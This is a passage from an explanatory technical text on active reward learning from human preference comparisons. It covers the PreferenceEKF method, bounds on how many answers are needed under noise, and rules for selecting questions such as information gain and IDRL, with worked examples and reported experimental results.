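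The usual substitute is an ensemble. The program trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and treats each as a draw from the belief. Where the networks disagree, it counts the reward as uncertain. It has to store all the networks and all the answers, and after each new answer it retrains every network on all the answers so far. So few draws also give only a rough approximation of the belief.

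Dropout needs only one network. The program repeatedly switches off a random part of it during both training and prediction, and each reduced network acts as a different draw from the belief. This takes less computation than an ensemble, but researchers dispute whether the variation between draws reflects real uncertainty about the reward.

Two other methods come closer to an exact belief. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the parameters of a trained network. Last-layer sampling trains the whole network as usual, then runs a random walk over only the final layer's parameters.

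### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, start from evidence that a network can solve a task by varying far fewer directions than it has parameters. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a Gaussian belief over 200 such directions:

θ = A z + θ*

Here θ is the full set of parameters, θ* is a fixed starting network, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed table that turns z into changes to the parameters. The program stores a mean for z and a 200 × 200 covariance table, which has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million.

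The program finds the directions by training the network for 420 steps on eight answered comparisons, taking 200 snapshots of the parameters along the way, and extracting the main directions in which the parameters moved. Random directions need no answers in advance, and in Zhou and Biyik's tests they worked about as well once the subspace was large enough.

The update comes from the extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the "object" is z and each answer is a measurement. Write m for the mean, Σ for the covariance table, and y for the answer, which is 1 if the person chose the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. In a slightly simplified form, the program does the following after each answer:

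1. It adds a small constant U to the variances in Σ, which keeps the belief from becoming too rigid.
2. It computes ŷ, the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the first trajectory according to the network at m.
3. It computes H, the slope of that probability with respect to z. This is ŷ(1 − ŷ) times the slope of the difference in reward.
4. It computes the gain K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V), where V is the assumed noise in the answers.
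5. It moves the mean to m + K(y − ŷ) and reduces the covariance to Σ − KHΣ.

The Kalman filter is exact only for straight-line relationships, so the extended Kalman filter replaces the curved Bradley-Terry formula with its tangent at the current mean. Zhou and Biyik recompute the tangent five times per answer to reduce the approximation error.

Suppose z is a single number, the difference in reward between two trajectories, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then ŷ is 0.5 and H is 0.25. With Zhou and Biyik's value for V, 0.07, the gain is 1.89, so if the person picks the first trajectory, the mean moves to 0.94 and the variance falls to 0.53. The actual variance of a fifty-fifty answer is 0.25, and with that value for V, the mean would move only to 0.40 and the variance to 0.80, almost exactly as in the Laplace example above. The lower setting therefore makes the program learn more from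 each answer than the Bradley-Terry model alone would justify. Zhou and Biyik found the results sensitive to all the noise settings, which are hard to tune in practice because a designer can't ask a person the same questions again and again.

To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a network, and has all the networks predict the answer to each possible query. Suppose half of them give the first trajectory a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%. The answer would give 0.71 bits of information about which half is right. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the answer is just as uncertain but gives no information about the reward.

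Zhou and Biyik tested the method on twelve tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After the eight initial comparisons, each program asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. A simulated answerer gave the wrong answer 5% to 15% of the time. The score measures how quickly the program's predictions of 3,000 other answers improved.

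| Method | Lead of PreferenceEKF in the score | Gain from choosing questions instead of asking at random | Running time when choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | 12 minutes |
| Ensemble of five | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | About five times as long |
| Dropout | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | Longer than PreferenceEKF |
| Laplace approximation | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 355 minutes |
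| Last-layer sampling | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 780 minutes |

PreferenceEKF clearly learned faster than three of the four alternatives and about as fast as last-layer sampling, which took 64 times as long to run. It saves much of this time by using only the latest answer, while the other methods go back over all the earlier ones. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn.

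However, PreferenceEKF did not learn significantly faster when it chose its questions than when it asked random ones. Its advantage in this experiment came from making better use of the answers. The ensemble gained much more from choosing its questions but still performed worse than PreferenceEKF.

PreferenceEKF also led in a separate test with five networks per method, so its lead is not just a result of drawing more networks. Its average log-likelihood on new answers was −0.22, against −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.77 for dropout. Random guessing would score −0.69. The ensemble came closest with 100 members, scoring −0.31 against PreferenceEKF's −0.26.

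A program is well calibrated if the answers it predicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. On one walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. On the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, it came second to the ensemble.

Images are harder because the filter's computation grows with the cube of the size of its input. For three tasks from V-D4RL, the image version of the benchmark, Zhou and Biyik used a pretrained image network to compress ten frames from 211,680 numbers to 512. They also needed 150 initial comparisons instead of eight. PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout, but choosing the questions helped on only some of the tasks. Zhou and Biyik left out the two slowest methods because they required too much computation.

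When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards learned from chosen questions in the D4RL tasks, better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. All five methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of policies trained on the true reward. When crowdworkers answered the questions, none of the methods predicted well, and choosing the questions didn't help. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. They leave open whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

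### What the starting belief does

The prior determines how much evidence each candidate needs. In the coffee example, suppose "person first" is true but starts at 1%, with the other three candidates at 33% each. The same two answers that raised it from 25% to 61% would now raise it only to 4%. Each answer in its favour makes it 1.64 times as probable relative to "all equal", so it needs eight such answers in a row to overtake that candidate. If the person errs as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, overtaking it takes about 16 answers on average.

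A bad prior also leads the program to ask the wrong questions. Suppose a query trades the level of the cup against clearance from the laptop, with features (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.9, 0.5). With four equally likely candidates, its information gain is 0.16 bits, the same as for the query with paths A and B. With "person first" at 1%, the cup-and-laptop query rises to 0.21 bits and the query with A and B drops to 0.08, so the program would ask about the cup and the laptop. Someone who cares mostly about their own space has no preference between those two paths, so their answer would be random and uninformative.

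Giving every candidate the same probability is not always neutral. Biyik and colleagues start with a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length 1 or less. With eight weights, half of the probability is on vectors longer than 0.92. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the length measures how consistently the person chooses, so this prior amounts to assuming that most people choose almost as consistently as the program allows. For a neural network, the important choice is the width of the prior. Zhou and Biyik found that PreferenceEKF improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse as it overfitted when the prior was too wide, and barely learned when it was too narrow. Demonstrations can provide a better starting point, as long as the program corrects for features the teacher neglected.

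If a candidate reward function starts with a probability of zero, no number of answers can raise it. Oh and colleagues, for example, don't allow negative weights, so their program can't represent a user who dislikes humour. However many jokes that user rejects, the lowest weight the program can give humour is zero, which would mean the user is indifferent to it.

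## Estimating how many answers are needed

Before the program asks any questions, a designer can estimate how many answers it will need. If that is more than anyone would be willing to give, the designer has to shrink the candidate set or get more information from each question.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the person never makes a mistake and the program asks q yes/no questions. There are 2^q possible sequences of answers. If two candidates would produce the same sequence, the program can't tell which of them is true, so with N candidates it needs 2^q ≥ N, or:

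q ≥ log₂ N

The reward with eight weights and ten values per weight has 10⁸ candidates. Since log₂ 10⁸ is about 26.6, the program needs at least 27 answers. The game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals needs at least 1,329 answers. Making the candidate set a thousand times larger adds about ten answers. If some candidates are likelier than others, the entropy of the starting belief replaces the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, as in twenty questions.

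Weights that can take any value have infinitely many candidates, so the budget depends on how precisely we want to know them. If the precision is a fraction of each weight's range, then for d weights:

bits needed ≈ d × log₂(1/precision)

Specifying eight weights to one part in ten takes 26.6 bits, and specifying them to one part in a hundred takes 53.2. Halving the error takes one more bit per weight. If the scale of the reward doesn't matter, a reward with d weights has only d − 1 numbers to learn. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, notes that no method can improve on this growth by more than a constant factor.

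PreferenceEKF, the method from the previous section, describes a neural network by 200 numbers. By the same calculation, determining each to one part in ten would take 664 bits. The program got only 68 answers, which carry at most 68 bits, so a session that short couldn't determine all the numbers that precisely. It could still predict other answers because good predictions don't require knowing all 200 numbers.

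### The cost of random errors

Now suppose that 10% of the answers are wrong, at random. Even someone who knew the true reward would be unsure what the person will say, and the entropy of that uncertainty is 0.47 bits. A yes/no answer has at most one bit of entropy in total, so at most 0.53 bits of it can be about the reward. For an error rate p:

information per answer ≤ 1 − H(p), where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

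Dividing 26.6 by 0.53 gives about 50 answers for 10⁸ candidates.

| Error rate | Most bits per answer | Answers for 10⁸ candidates | Answers for 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 27 | 1,329 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 37 | 1,862 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 50 | 2,502 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 96 | 4,778 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 224 | 11,194 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 915 | about 45,700 |

Going from 10% to 20% errors nearly doubles the budget, so clearer questions can save more answers than a smaller candidate set.

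The formula comes from the theory of noisy communication. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) applies this theory to finding a number's place in an ordered list, treating the place as the message and each question as one use of a channel that sometimes introduces errors. For long lists, an average of log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) questions is necessary, and very nearly enough, to make the chance of a wrong result approach zero.

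A designer who wants a stated level of confidence has to add some answers at the end. For the ordered list, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives this lower bound on the average number of answers, which holds when N is large:

(1 − δ) × log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p)]

Here δ is the accepted chance of ending with the wrong candidate. The second term is the number of answers needed to confirm the result. At a 10% error rate, each correct answer multiplies the odds of the true place over a neighbouring one by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. The factor of 2 appears because the program has to rule out a neighbour on each side. With 10⁸ candidates and δ at 1%, the two terms are 49.5 and 5.2, which add up to about 55 answers. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the total only to about 66.

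A person's error rate can depend on which option is better. Someone who leans towards the first option might be wrong 10% of the time when the first path is better and 30% of the time when the second is. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the calculation to unequal error rates. In this example, an answer provides up to 0.30 bits of information, slightly more than the 0.28 bits from someone who errs 20% of the time in both directions. A bias therefore adds few questions if the program accounts for it.

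Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer can deal with errors, but it wastes answers. To get all 27 majority answers right with 99% confidence, the program would have to ask each question 11 times, for a total of 297 answers instead of about 55. Nowak shows that this waste grows with the number of candidates. Updating a belief by Bayes' rule avoids it, because the program can move on from a doubtful answer and let later answers correct it.

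### When a question can halve the candidates

So far, every question has split the candidates evenly. *Generalised binary search* tries to come as close to this as the permitted queries allow:

1. For each permitted query, count how many of the remaining candidates predict each answer.
2. Ask the query with the most even split.
3. Remove the candidates that predicted the other answer, and repeat until one is left.

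Finding the right one of N candidates can take about log₂ N questions or about N, depending on which questions are allowed. Suppose the table has 100 coasters, the person wants the cup on one particular coaster, and the robot can only ask whether a given coaster is better than the bare table. Each "no" removes one candidate, so the robot may need 99 questions. If it could ask whether the correct coaster is in the left half of those remaining, seven questions would be enough. Nowak gives an abstract version of this example, with disjoint intervals in place of coasters, and points out that no cleverer strategy helps, so reducing the number of questions requires a different type of question.

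An even split is easier to guarantee when rewards are weighted sums of features. A candidate with weights w predicts the answer from the sign of w · ψ, where ψ is the difference between the two trajectories' features. Swapping the trajectories turns ψ into −ψ and reverses every prediction, so if 70% of the candidates favour the first trajectory at ψ, 30% do at −ψ. If the query changes gradually from ψ to −ψ, the predictions flip one candidate at a time, and at some point the split is even.

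Nowak proves that generalised binary search then needs at most 1.71 × log₂ N questions, however many features there are. For 10⁸ candidates, that is at most 46 questions. The factor of 1.71 allows for uneven splits, such as when three candidates remain and the best question may remove only one. While the set is large, the splits are almost even, so the actual number is closer to 27.

The argument requires that the robot can produce every ψ along the way. A robot with only four paths can offer six comparisons, and any one of them might not split the candidates evenly. The argument also relies on the symmetry of comparisons. If the program asks whether a single path is acceptable, the dividing line is no longer at zero, and in Nowak's worst case the number of questions grows as 2^d × log N, where 2^d is 256 for eight features.

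*Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) measures a query by its *split constant* β, the share of the remaining candidates on the smaller side of the split. If a query with a split constant of at least β is always available, generalised binary search needs at most log₂ N / −log₂(1 − β) questions for N candidates. This bound is for the worst case, in which the true reward is always on the larger side. If the candidates are equally likely and every split is exactly β, the average number of questions is log₂ N / H(β), where H is the binary entropy.

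| Share on the smaller side | Worst case for 10⁸ candidates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27 | 27 |
| 1/3 | 46 | 29 |
| 1/5 | 83 | 37 |
| 1/10 | 175 | 57 |
| 1/100 | 1,833 | 329 |

On average, then, moderately uneven splits are cheap, and a designer needn't search for perfect halves.

The last row assumes that every question splits off 1% of the remaining candidates. Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021), in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, consider questions that can single out at most k candidates. If k is a million, a question can at first split off only 1% of the 10⁸ candidates, but that share grows as the set shrinks. The program needs 119 questions in all, 99 to get down to a million candidates and 20 more to finish.

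Mussmann and Liang also show when a fixed pool of queries offers good splits. In one of their examples, the queries are points on the edge of a convex shape and each candidate is a straight line dividing them. If every line leaves at least a quarter of the points on each side, at most 3.2 × log₂ N questions are enough. Without that condition, the number of questions needed grows at least as fast as √N for any method, because the program can't distinguish a candidate that differs from the rest on a single query until it asks that query.

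A small pool of questions can be enough if they suit the candidates. Dagan and colleagues consider lists of ordered values, such as our eight weights with ten values each. For any starting belief with entropy H, a program can find the right list in at most H + 8 questions on average, using only 160 different questions of the form "is this weight below c?" and "is this weight equal to c?". We can't ask about a weight directly by comparing two paths, but we can ask about the ratio of two weights. If one path has 0.2 more clearance from the laptop and 0.4 less from the person, someone who picks it shows that the laptop's weight is more than twice the person's.

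Finding the best possible plan of questions is computationally intractable in general, so designers need an estimate. Uneven splits and random errors combine as follows:

information per answer = H(β(1 − p) + (1 − β)p) − H(p)

If each question puts a fifth of the candidates on the smaller side and the error rate is 10%, each answer provides an average of 0.36 bits, so 10⁸ candidates need about 74 answers, plus a few to confirm the result. When the error rate varies between questions, as it does under the Bradley-Terry model, the designer can run the program with a simulated answerer and divide the starting entropy by the average information gain per answer. In the coffee example, the starting entropy was 2 bits and the first question's information gain was 0.16 bits. If later questions did no better, even those four candidates would need about 12 answers.

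The guarantees are weaker when answers are noisy. For weighted sums, Nowak proves that a version of generalised binary search that tracks the probability of each candidate can find the right one of 10⁸ candidates with 99% confidence in 219 answers, if 10% of answers are wrong. This is four times the lower bound. The proof requires a fixed limit below 50% that the error rate never exceeds on any question. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't meet this requirement, because its error rate approaches 50% as the two rewards being compared get closer.

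### The game with lies

Random errors leave some chance of a wrong result. If the designer can instead limit the number of wrong answers, say to one, the program's result is certain to be correct. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently posed this problem as a version of twenty questions in which one player thinks of a number between 1 and a million and may lie once. Twenty questions are enough if the player never lies, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that allowing one lie raises the minimum to 25.

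A counting argument shows why 24 are too few. With q questions, each number can produce q + 1 sequences of answers: one without a lie, and one for each place where the lie could be. The sequences for different numbers must not overlap, so:

N × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q

For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the two sides are 26 million and about 33.6 million.

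*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy that achieves this. The questioner first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. One number then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one, so 21 remain. The questioner next asks whether the number is in a group of 12, made up of the one that fits every answer and 11 of the others. If the answer is "no", ten numbers remain. For each of them the lie has already happened, so four ordinary questions are enough to identify the right one. If the answer is "yes", the group of 12 remains, and the questioner splits it in the same way with the other four questions.

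If more lies are permitted, the number of ways to place them among the q answers replaces q + 1. Finding one number among a million then takes at least 29 questions with two lies and 33 with three. According to Fraknói and colleagues, the best strategy needs at most one question beyond this bound for each permitted lie.

*Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) distinguishes a fixed number of errors from errors that make up a fixed fraction of the answers. As the search gets longer, the extra questions needed to handle a fixed number of errors become a smaller share of the total, which doesn't happen with a fixed fraction. For a search of a given length, the two can still require similar numbers of questions. For example, searching 10⁸ candidates takes at least 48 questions with up to five errors, compared with 50 at a random error rate of 10%.

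A lie adds many more questions when each question can single out only a small share of the candidates. If the program can ask any question, one lie raises the number of answers needed for 10⁸ candidates from 27 to 32. If each question can single out at most a million of them, one lie raises the number from 119 to 219, according to Fraknói and colleagues' formula. The person can use the lie to give a wrong "no", so the program has to go over all the candidates twice.

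### Rewards without features

Drago and colleagues count the questions needed when the reward has no features, only a separate number for every combination of state, action and step. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are H × S × A numbers. They let the program show the person any sequence of states and actions, and they first assume that the person makes no errors.

To find the compatible rewards, those that predict the right answer to every comparison, the program must at least put the SA state-action pairs in order at each step. It can compare two of them by showing trajectories that differ only at that step. If the program has to fix all its questions beforehand, it needs a question for every two state-action pairs at every step:

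H × SA(SA − 1)/2 questions

A list of questions fixed in advance must include every pairwise comparison, because only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in the preference order ranks higher, and nobody knows beforehand which items will be neighbours. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the task becomes sorting. Once the person has preferred x to y and y to z, there is no need to compare x with z. The number of questions then only needs to grow as H × SA × log₂(SA).

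With five states, four actions and five steps, SA is 20 and H is 5. The fixed list needs 5 × 190 = 950 questions. The growth rate doesn't give an exact number for the adaptive program, but the counting bound gives a minimum. Twenty items can be ordered in 20! ways, and log₂(20!) is 61.1, so five steps need at least 306 answers. Adding the items one at a time and finding each one's place by binary search takes at most 69 questions per step, or 345 in all. With 100 state-action pairs and still five steps, the fixed list needs 24,750 questions, while the counting bound is 2,624.

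These numbers are minimums, because even a perfect ranking at every step doesn't determine which of two trajectories is better when one has the higher reward at the first step and the lower one at the second. The numbers are large because nothing connects the 100 rewards. If eight features determined them all, the estimate would again be a few dozen answers. If we didn't even assume that a trajectory's reward is a sum over its steps, each of the 20⁵ = 3.2 million trajectories would have to appear in some question, which would take at least 1.6 million questions.

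Drago and colleagues also prove that stopping early can be as bad as asking no questions. If one question is removed from any set that is just sufficient, then in some environment the error in the reward can be as large as R_max, the largest reward possible. For example, if the missing question compares the two best items, x and y, the other answers fit a reward that gives x almost R_max and y almost nothing, and they fit the reverse equally well.

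This is a worst case, which arises because error-free answers don't determine the size of the gaps between the items. It concerns the values in the reward, so mixing up x and y may hardly affect the robot's behaviour if they are almost equally good. A program with a few shared features is also less vulnerable to it, since answers about other items limit how far apart x and y can be.

### What changes with Bradley-Terry answers

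If the person could state the Bradley-Terry probability of each answer exactly, the program could arrange the 20 items in a chain and compare each with the next. This would take H × (SA − 1) = 95 questions, fewer than sorting, and would give the differences in reward between items as well as their order.

Real people pick an option but don't report the probability of picking it, so the program has to estimate each probability by repeating the question. When the two options are equally good, it takes about 400 answers to measure the difference in reward with a standard error of 0.1. When the difference is 1.5, as between paths A and B for the laptop-minded person, it takes about 670, and when the difference is 4, about 5,700. A difference of 4 takes so many because the person almost always gives the same answer, which shows that the difference is large but reveals little about its exact size.

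Close comparisons are therefore the most useful for measuring a reward, and Drago and colleagues' method looks for a chain of them. The researchers suggest that the usefulness of close comparisons may reflect a weakness of the Bradley-Terry model, since one would expect clear preferences to be more informative. Even in the best case, asking 95 questions 400 times each requires 38,000 answers, and the errors add up along the chain. But stopping early now gives an approximate result instead of none, because the error shrinks gradually, halving each time the number of answers quadruples.

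In simulations with nine state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and 1, and the least demanding setting, the program went through its remaining comparisons 342 times on average just to choose the chain. With rewards up to 5 and the strictest setting, it went through them about 191,000 times. The learned rewards led to nearly perfect behaviour, even when the permitted error was so large that it guaranteed almost nothing. At the loosest tolerance tested, the resulting policy earned 3.572 on average, compared with 3.576 for the best policy. Good behaviour in these small environments therefore required far fewer answers than the guarantee does.

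Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, aim only for a nearly optimal policy. Their program first explores the environment without any reward, then asks a person whether selected actions were good or bad. For tasks with H steps and rewards based on d features, the number of answers needed grows as H × d², apart from logarithmic factors. It doesn't grow with the complexity of the environment or with how close to optimal the policy has to be, because each action's reward is either 0 or 1 and the program only has to learn which side of 50% the person's answers fall on. The person must also be right about every action more than half the time, by a fixed margin. For eight features and five steps, H × d² is 320, but the number of answers needed also depends on an unknown constant, so the formula shows only how that number grows when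 the designer adds features or steps.

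## Choosing the next question

A program needs fewer answers if it asks questions whose answers reveal more. At each step, an active program uses its current belief to score every question it could ask, then asks the one with the highest score. Selection rules differ in how they compute that score.

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates, so the entropy of the belief is 3 bits, and the program can choose between three queries:

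- **Query A.** Four candidates favour the first trajectory and four favour the second. The two are fairly similar, so the person picks the one with the higher reward only 90% of the time.
- **Query B.** Two candidates favour the first trajectory and six favour the second. The difference is obvious, so the person picks correctly 99% of the time.
- **Query C.** The program shows the same trajectory twice, and the person picks at random.

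### Volume removal

The volume that an answer removes is the total probability that the candidates lose in Bayes' rule before the rescaling. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score a query by the volume that its less favourable answer would remove:

score = the smaller of E[1 − P(first | w)] and E[1 − P(second | w)]

where E is the average over the belief and w is a candidate. The idea is that a good question eliminates a lot whichever way the person answers.

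Query A scores 0.5. For query B, the average probability of the answer "second" is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.745, so that answer would remove only 0.255. Query C also scores 0.5, because every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. But all eight candidates lose half their weight, and rescaling restores it, so the belief doesn't change.

A second version of the rule averages over the two answers instead of taking the worse one. This raises B's score to 0.38 but leaves A and C tied at 0.5. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that no query can score higher than a pair of identical trajectories under this version. In its example, a robot knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, which splits the possible speeds in half but is nearly impossible to answer. The rule had worked reasonably well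 in earlier studies because the search for the best query usually got stuck before finding the useless optimum.

### Disagreement between candidates

With two possible answers, volume removal simply looks for the query whose average predicted answer is closest to 50%. That average can be 50% because the candidates disagree or because none of them can predict the answer. A disagreement rule separates the two cases by measuring how much the predictions vary:

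score = average of (p_w − p̄)²

where p_w is the probability of "first" according to candidate w, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. Query A scores 0.16, B scores 0.18 and C scores 0. The rule is easy to use with an ensemble of neural networks, and Christiano and colleagues used it that way in 2017.

Variance undervalues questions that would reliably single out a few candidates. A 4/4 split with 85% reliable answers scores 0.12, more than the 0.11 of a 1/7 split with 99% reliable answers. Yet the 1/7 split reduces the entropy by 0.48 bits on average, and the 4/4 split by 0.39. In an ensemble, five networks may also disagree for reasons that have little to do with what the person wants, such as their random starting points.

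### Information gain

Information gain measures the expected reduction in entropy directly. The program could work out the new belief for each possible answer, but there is an easier formula that gives the same result:

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer | candidate)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even given the true reward, because the person doesn't always answer consistently. A query therefore scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

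For query A, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47, which leaves the 0.53 bits already calculated for a 10% error rate. For B, the first term is lower, at 0.82 bits, but the second is only 0.08, which leaves 0.74. For C, both terms are 1 bit, which leaves 0.

| Selection rule | Query A | Query B | Query C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal, worse answer | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.50 | A or C |
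| Volume removal, average | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | A or C |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0 | B |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0 | B |

The program asks B and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

| Answer to B | Chance of this answer | Each of the two candidates favouring "first" | Each of the six favouring "second" | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 25.5% | 48.5% | 0.5% | 1.24 bits |
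| "Second" | 74.5% | 0.2% | 16.6% | 2.61 bits |

The more likely answer reduces the entropy by 0.39 bits, and the less likely one by 1.76 bits. The average reduction, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.74 bits.

The program then recomputes the scores. If the person said "first", asking B a second time would add only 0.16 bits. Asking A would still add 0.53 bits if A splits both of B's groups in half, so the program asks A next.

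With a continuous set of weights, the program applies the same formula to samples from the belief, which takes about as much computation as volume removal. A designer can also subtract a penalty for each question to decide when to stop asking.

Information gain depends on the answer model. If the model predicts that a person can easily tell two trajectories apart when they can't, the program will overrate the query comparing them.

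### The easy-questions study

*Asking Easy Questions* compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. The researchers drew 100 random sets of true weights. For each set, a simulated answerer responded to questions from a pool of 500,000, making mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers measured success by the average cosine between the true weights and samples from the belief.

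Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers per run:

| Task | Wrong answers with information gain | Wrong answers with volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The difference was largest in the early questions. Random questions produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so most of this difference comes from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions. Letting the simulated answerer say "about equal" helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer had the top score, but information gain still learned faster. It also learned faster in a test on three of the tasks where the program searched all possible trajectories instead of a fixed pool.

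The researchers then tested both rules on people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each rule and mixed in random order, without knowing which rule produced which question. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, but this difference was significant only for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).

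At the end of the two simulated tasks, people compared the best trajectory under each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that information gain is the better of the two rules with real people. The study was small, though, and the researchers first had participants rank the features by importance to make their answers more consistent.

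### Questions that could change the decision

Information gain gives every bit the same value, even if the program's behaviour doesn't depend on it. In the coffee example, suppose only "person first" and "all equal" remain, at 50% each. Finding out which is true gives one bit of information. In the original room, path B is the best choice under this belief, with an expected reward of 3.9. A robot that knew the true reward would take D under "person first" and B under "all equal", for an average of 3.95, so the bit is worth 0.05 points of reward. In the new room with paths E and F, the best choice without further questions also earns 3.9, but knowing the true reward would raise the average to 4.35, so the same bit is worth 0.45 points, nine times as much.

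The *expected value of information* scores a query by this improvement:

value = [Σ P(answer) × best expected reward after that answer] − best expected reward now

For example, the program could ask the person to compare the level path C with the tilted path D. The answer provides 0.08 bits of information in either room. In the new room, the question is worth 0.07 points because the answer "D" would make the robot switch from F to E. In the original room, it is worth exactly zero because path B remains the best choice until "person first" reaches 80%, and the answer "D" raises it only to 62%.

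Because the rule evaluates one question at a time, it can give every question a value of zero even when several answers together would change the robot's choice. In the original room, all six comparisons between the four paths are worth zero, since no single answer could change that choice. But three answers of "D" in a row would raise the probability of "person first" to 81% and make the robot switch.

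### Comparing the candidates' favourite trajectories

Another way to concentrate on decisions is to let the person choose between the trajectories that two candidates recommend. Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith proposed this in 2020. Their program looks for two candidates, a and b, that are both probable and would be costly to confuse:

score = P(a) × P(b) × [R_a(τ_a) − R_a(τ_b) + R_b(τ_b) − R_b(τ_a)]

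Here R_a is candidate a's reward function, and τ_a is the best trajectory under it. The terms in brackets are the regret from planning with b when a is true, plus the regret from planning with a when b is true. The program finds the pair with the highest score and asks the person to compare τ_a with τ_b.

In the new room, path E is best under "person first" and path F is best under "all equal". The two regrets are 0.9 and 1.2, so the score is 0.25 × 2.1 = 0.53. Comparing E with F is also fairly easy, because one path is clearly better under each candidate. The information gain is 0.17 bits, twice that of comparing C with D.

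*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports that this rule finds the best trajectory faster than information gain. Its main drawback is that the program has to find the best trajectory for every candidate it considers, which can be slow or impossible for a complicated robot. The rule also works only for comparisons of complete trajectories, so it can't choose questions that ask for ratings, for example, or that compare short clips.

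### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner and colleagues combine information gain with this focus on decisions. In their introductory example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person. It doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods, but it can ask for ratings. Only two routes could be best, and both collect the cherry and miss the pear. The robot therefore only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, while a program that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four.

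Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), chooses each question as follows:

1. It draws several reward functions from the belief and finds a good policy for each one. These are the candidate policies.
2. It picks the two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which it is most uncertain about the difference in total reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂).
3. It asks the query whose answer has the highest information gain about that difference:

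query = the q that maximises I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

where I is the information gain. With the Gaussian process described earlier, the program can compute steps 2 and 3 exactly. It picks the two policies whose difference has the largest variance, then the query that would leave the smallest variance. The query doesn't have to show either policy, so the method works with ratings, single states and short clips as well as comparisons.

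Lindner and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated answerer rated clips of behaviour. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, so lower is better:

| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, updating the policies 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
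| IDRL, updating the policies once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did slightly worse here than choosing them at random. That method spread its questions over the whole corridor, while IDRL's questions first covered the area near the start, then areas further along as the robot learned to walk further. IDRL's learned reward led to much better behaviour, though it wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

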